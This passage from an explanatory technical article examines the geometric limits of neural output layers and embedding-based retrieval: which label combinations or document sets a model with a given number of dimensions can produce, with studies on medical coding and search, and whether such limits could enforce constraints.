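In general, let N(n, d) be the largest number of regions for n labels in d dimensions. The boundary of a new label is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, which the existing boundaries divide into at most N(n − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each piece cuts one existing region in two, so

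N(n, d) = N(n − 1, d) + N(n − 1, d − 1).

The solution is

N(n, d) = 2 · Σ C(n − 1, i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For three labels in two dimensions this gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6. With 20 labels, ten dimensions allow exactly half of the 1,048,576 patterns, while five dimensions allow only 10,072, or about 1%. Changing the weights can change which patterns are possible, but not increase their number beyond this limit.

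In the traffic-light example, the three scores always add up to zero, so they can never be all positive or all negative. Raising each threshold slightly above zero makes "no lights" possible but leaves "all three lights" impossible, so seven of the eight patterns can occur.

In *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023) looked for label combinations that the geometry rules out in systems that label medical records, biomedical articles and photographs. The medical system had 8,921 diagnostic codes. When its output layer had 200 dimensions or fewer, it could not produce some combinations of codes that belonged to real records in the test data. With 50 dimensions, one of these impossible combinations had only seven codes. With more than 200 dimensions, the system could produce every combination in the test data, but future records might contain combinations it cannot produce.

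They also designed an output layer with 2k + 1 dimensions that is guaranteed to be able to predict every pattern with at most k positive labels. It places the labels around a circle and computes their scores as a sum of waves, each of which completes at most k cycles around the circle. One dimension sets a constant level, and each of the k frequencies needs two more, for a sine and a cosine. The curve can cross zero up to 2k times. Since a single positive label surrounded by negative ones needs two crossings, any k labels can be positive while the rest are negative. No medical record in the data had more than 80 codes, so 161 dimensions are enough for all 8,921 codes.

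The guarantee depends on perfect precision. As the number of labels grows, some regions become so small that a slight error in the activation changes the answer. Grivas and colleagues therefore added ordinary trainable dimensions to enlarge these regions. The combined layer matched or exceeded the accuracy of a standard one, sometimes with about half as many trainable parameters.

### Sets of documents that a search can't return

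Many search systems have a related limit. They represent each document and each query as a single vector, called an embedding, and return the k documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query vector. A language model's output layer does the same calculation with tokens instead of documents. If "cold", "mild" and "hot" were documents, a search for the top two could return "cold" and "mild" or "mild" and "hot", but never "cold" and "hot".

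*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many dimensions a system needs to be able to return any set of k documents. The calculation assumes that all vectors have length 1 and that every document in the set must outscore every document outside it by some margin, for example 0.2.

If two queries should return different sets, one must score some document i at least 0.2 above another document j, and the other must do the reverse. The difference between the queries therefore has a dot product of at least 0.4 with the difference between the documents. The difference between the documents has a length of at most 2, so the queries must be at least 0.2 apart. Balls of radius 0.1 around the queries then don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1.1. In d dimensions, the large ball has 11ᵈ times the volume of a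 small one, so the system can return at most 11ᵈ different sets. The table shows the minimum number of dimensions this implies.

| Documents | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 100 million | 16 | 71 | 617 | 5,217 |

The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions. Without the margin, about 2k dimensions would be enough for any number of documents, but only with infinite precision.

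In practice, vectors seem to need more dimensions than this minimum. Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to return every possible pair of documents, ignoring what the documents said. For 100 documents, this took more than 18 dimensions, while the theoretical minimum is 4. Extrapolating from such small tests, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions are enough for all pairs from about 4 million documents.

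They also wrote a simple test in which each document lists things that one person likes, and each query asks who likes a particular thing. Two documents answer each query. In a version with only 46 documents, the best embedding model's top two results included less than 60% of the correct documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all the documents and queries together, answered every query correctly.

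A lack of dimensions can't explain why the embedding models failed on the 46-document version, because they had at least 1,024 dimensions and directly adjusted vectors solved it with 12. Training one model on similar examples barely helped, but training it on the test itself raised its score on the top two results to as high as 96.5%. The right answers were therefore geometrically possible, but the model had not learned a general way to place the vectors to produce them.

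### Rules or accidents?

These limits are poorly suited to enforcing most constraints, because an unargmaxable token can't be the most probable token in any context, while most constraints exclude an output only in some contexts. In Sudoku, each of the 729 moves is legal in some puzzle, so a model that could never choose one of them would make more mistakes. The unargmaxable tokens in the translation models were mostly rare fragments, which training did little to keep available.

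Limits on combinations are more promising. Suppose a system has to say in which months a plant flowers, and every plant it covers flowers in one unbroken period. The wave design with k = 1 can enforce this rule exactly, using only three dimensions, if we arrange the months in order around the circle. A single wave, raised or lowered by a constant, is positive along one unbroken arc, so the system can answer "November to February" but never "March and August". Of the 4,096 patterns, it can produce exactly 134, which are the 132 unbroken periods (12 starting months times 11 lengths) plus "never" and "all year".

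This works because the designer ordered the months around the circle so that the excluded patterns are the invalid ones. If we shuffled the months, the layer would still allow 134 patterns, but most of them would be invalid.

Mutual exclusion among three or more labels is harder to enforce this way. Their vectors can't all be opposite to one another, so something also has to limit the length of activations. For example, four seasons could have vectors at 90-degree intervals around a circle, each with a threshold of 0.71. An activation of length 1 can pass at most one of these thresholds, but one of length 2 that points halfway between spring and summer passes both. Many transformers normalise the final activation, which could provide this limit.

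Training could produce such an arrangement without anyone designing it, because it rewards a model for keeping valid patterns possible but gives no reward for keeping invalid ones possible. However, the combinations that Grivas and colleagues found could not be output came from real medical records, so the geometry was excluding correct answers. They did not check how many invalid combinations it also excluded. If training had shaped the limits to fit the constraint, invalid combinations would be impossible to output more often than equally rare valid ones with the same number of labels.

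An excluded pattern of labels can still have a positive probability. If a flowering model's activation is zero, each month has a probability of ½. A program that samples the months independently would then produce "March and August" once in 4,096 attempts on average, as often as any other pattern.

A language model also writes one token at a time, with a new activation for each, so the output layer does not prevent it from writing "alive" in one sentence and "dead" in the next. In principle, limits can still arise over longer text. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) divides the space of final activations according to the next n tokens a model is most likely to write. These regions shrink exponentially as n grows, until some are too small for the model to reach. But this limits how many continuations the model can produce, regardless of whether they are consistent.

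The program that runs the model can exclude a token in one context and allow it in another. To exclude it, the program sets the token's score to minus infinity before softmax, which makes its probability exactly zero. In Sudoku, such a program could check the board before each move and exclude all illegal moves, whatever the model's activations represent.
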